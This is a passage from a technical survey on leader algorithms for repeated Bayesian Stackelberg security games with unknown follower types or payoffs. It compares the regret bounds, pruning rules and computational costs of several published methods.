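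Personnat and colleagues avoid this by treating each region as one option in a bandit problem, where a player must repeatedly choose among options with unknown average rewards. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their algorithm gives each region the score

```
estimated value of its best commitment + √(4(N + 1)·log(3T) / n)
```

where n is the number of rounds it has spent in that region. It plays the region with the highest score, so regions it has rarely tried get a large bonus. Followers' actions in one region are not used to estimate the values of others, so the number of regions enters the regret bound directly, inside a square root, and not through its logarithm. An alternative method treats the leader's utility as a linear function of the unknown probabilities and has regret of order S·√T with one follower.

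The researchers simulated both methods 2,000 times on a game with two followers, two actions per player and six types per follower. The region method had lower regret, although the bounds in the table favour the linear method, with a factor of 36 against 68. This is probably because the general bound on the number of regions is far too high for this game. It allows 2,304 regions, but with two leader actions and 12 indifference points there are at most 13, which reduces the region method's factor to about 5.

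The bonus is also large. In the two-target game with T = 10,000, it is still 1.1 after 100 rounds in a region, more than the whole range of payoffs. Ties are another problem. The commitment x1 = 2/3 lies in two regions, and type 1 breaks the tie by attacking Target 1. If the defender plays it as the best commitment in the region from 2/3 to 1, she will see attacks that the region's assignment excludes, and the algorithm will count them as evidence about the whole region. The defender can avoid this by playing slightly inside each region.

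### What the leader must compute in each round

The type-feedback algorithm solves a Bayesian Stackelberg game in every round, using observed type frequencies in place of p_s. Personnat and colleagues solve it with one linear program per region, but HUNTER or DOBSS could also solve it. Stopping either solver once its error is at most e adds at most e to that round's regret, so total regret stays of order √T if e shrinks as 1/√t.

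HUNTER took 17.7 seconds on games with 50 types and five actions. This delay hardly matters if a round is a day of patrols, but solving the game in each of 10,000 rounds would take 49 hours. The leader could instead solve it again only when the number of rounds has doubled. That would require 14 solutions, or about four minutes of computation. The leader would always use at least half the available data, so the error bound would rise by a factor of at most about √2.

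The region method for action feedback estimates action frequencies separately in each region, so it solves one linear program per region instead of solving the Bayesian Stackelberg game as a whole. The pseudocode solves all of these programs again every round, although only the region just played has new data. More seriously, the method must list every region and play each one once before it can compare them, and with 50 types and five actions per player there can be up to 2.6 billion regions. The linear method is worse still, because its linear program has variables for all J^S assignments. The paper plots regret but reports no running times.

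### When the payoffs are unknown too

Bollini and colleagues drop the assumption that the leader knows the followers' payoffs. Their leader also doesn't know how likely each type is. It knows its own payoffs, the number of types, and how many bits it takes to write down a follower payoff.

Bollini and colleagues prove that, with action feedback, the leader may need impractically many rounds to find a good commitment. Their game has three leader actions, so the commitments form a triangle, which the proof cuts into about 4^b small triangles, where b is proportional to the number of bits in the payoffs. In one hidden triangle, every type plays an action that earns the leader 1. Elsewhere the leader earns 0, and the three equally likely types play three different actions, so the leader sees each action a third of the time wherever it plays. A failed attempt therefore rules out at most six triangles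 and doesn't help the leader choose where to look next. For 32-bit payoffs, they put the regret on the order of 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19.

Type feedback removes the difficulty, because the action of a known type shows which side of the hidden triangle the commitment is on. For this case, Bollini and colleagues give an algorithm that works in epochs, each with an accuracy ε that starts at 1/S and halves every time. An epoch has three steps:

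1. **Estimate the probabilities.** The leader plays any commitment it has not discarded for about log(2S/δ)/(2ε²) rounds, where δ is the accepted chance of failure, and counts the types. Every estimate is then within ε of the truth. The leader includes types with an estimate of at least 2ε and leaves rarer ones for later.
2. **Map the responses.** For each newly included type, the leader finds where its best response changes among the remaining commitments. To test one commitment, it repeats it until that type appears, which takes about 1/ε rounds. Mapping very rare types would take too long.
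3. **Discard bad commitments.** The leader estimates the utility of each remaining commitment from the included types. The highest estimate minus 6Sε is a lower bound on the optimum. The leader discards a commitment if its own estimate plus 3Sε is below that bound.

With high probability, an optimal commitment is never eliminated, and all remaining commitments are within 14Sε of the optimum. Sampling in an epoch takes about 1/ε² rounds, each with a loss proportional to Sε, so the epoch adds about S/ε to the regret. This amount doubles with each epoch, so the last epoch dominates the total, and 1/ε can reach only about √T in T rounds. The full bound is of order S²·√T, plus a term that grows with log²T and is polynomial in the size of the game if N is fixed. Exponential growth with N is unavoidable even with one follower type.

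The table shows the two-target game over a million rounds with a 5 per cent chance of failure. It assumes that the estimates equal the true values and counts only the rounds in step 1.

| Epoch | ε | Rounds, about | Types included | Values of x1 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 61 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 970 | 1 and 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 3,900 | 1 and 2 | 0 to 0.81 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 15,500 | 1 and 2 | 0 to 0.67 |
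| 7 | 1/128 | 62,000 | 1 and 2 | 0.23 to 0.67 |
| 8 | 1/256 | 248,000 | 1 and 2 | 0.37 to 0.67 |

The million rounds end during the ninth epoch, before x1 = 1/2 has been discarded. Discarding it would take an epoch of more than 250 million rounds. The margins are this wide because the proof has to hold for every game. Step 1 works with any surviving commitment, so a practical version could play the one with the highest estimate and lose much less.

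### Two kinds of pruning

Branch and bound uses the same rule as step 3. HUNTER gets its upper bounds from a relaxation of a fully specified game, so they are certain apart from rounding errors, and more computation tightens them. In the learning algorithm, both bounds are an estimate plus or minus a margin. They hold only with high probability, and only more rounds of play can tighten them. HUNTER solved the two-target game with three linear programs because its input included the numbers that the learner has to estimate through play.

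The learning algorithm also builds a tree of partial assignments. Each newly included type adds a level. When no remaining commitment induces a partial assignment, the algorithm drops every extension of that assignment without playing a round. It can also cut away part of a region, whereas branch and bound keeps or discards an assignment as a whole.

To find the highest estimate in step 3, the leader solves a Bayesian Stackelberg game with the included types, their estimated probabilities and the learned response regions. The leader does this once per epoch, at most 11 times in a million rounds. A solver like HUNTER could find the highest estimate, but the algorithm also needs the remaining regions, which its pseudocode finds by looping over every assignment. Bollini and colleagues report no experiments or running times.

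### One unknown follower in every round

Earlier work assumes that the leader faces the same follower in every round. Letchford and colleagues (2009) studied how to discover that follower's payoffs in few rounds, without counting the payoff the leader loses in those rounds. Marecki, Tesauro and Segal instead maximised the leader's total payoff in *Playing Repeated Stackelberg Games with Unknown Opponents* (2012). Their leader knows the probabilities of the types but not which type it faces, and plans all its rounds in advance.

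In their example, the leader guards one of two terminals for two rounds and knows nothing about the attacker's preferences. Guarding Terminal 1 earns 6 if the attacker strikes there and −2 if he strikes Terminal 2. Guarding Terminal 2 earns 3 and 1 in those cases. If the leader starts with Terminal 1 and the attacker strikes it, the leader guards it again and earns 12 in total. Otherwise, the leader switches and expects 0 in total. Starting with Terminal 1 therefore earns 6 on average, compared with 4.5 for starting with Terminal 2.

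Longer games have too many histories to work out by hand, so Marecki and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many plays of the game and concentrates on the most promising choices. Each simulation draws a type from the known probabilities. As in ASAP, the leader plays each action with a probability that is a multiple of a fixed fraction.

The search also prunes commitments. If a follower's type never changes, the commitments to which he responds with a given action form a convex set. For example, if he plays action 1 at x1 = 0.25 and action 2 at x1 = 0.75, he cannot play action 2 below 0.25. The upper bound for an untried commitment is the leader's best payoff over the follower actions still possible there. The leader can skip the commitment if this bound is no better than a payoff it has already obtained. These bounds are certain, unlike those from samples, but a skipped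 commitment might have revealed something useful for later rounds. On games with ten rounds, two actions per player and probabilities in steps of 1/16, pruning cut the simulations from 5.2 to 4.2 million and the running time from 2,903 to 2,626 seconds.

All these methods assume that the follower ignores the future. A follower who expects to return may hide his preferences so that the leader treats him better later. In repeated pricing, if the buyer is patient and his value for the product never changes, the seller cannot earn more by changing the price than by keeping the best fixed price. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows that pricing is an exception. In random games that meet a condition on how the payoffs are drawn, the probability that the leader can gain by learning approaches 1 as the number of types grows. The paper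 computes the best policy with a mixed-integer linear program, which is again NP-hard, and also gives a faster heuristic that learns only in the first few rounds.
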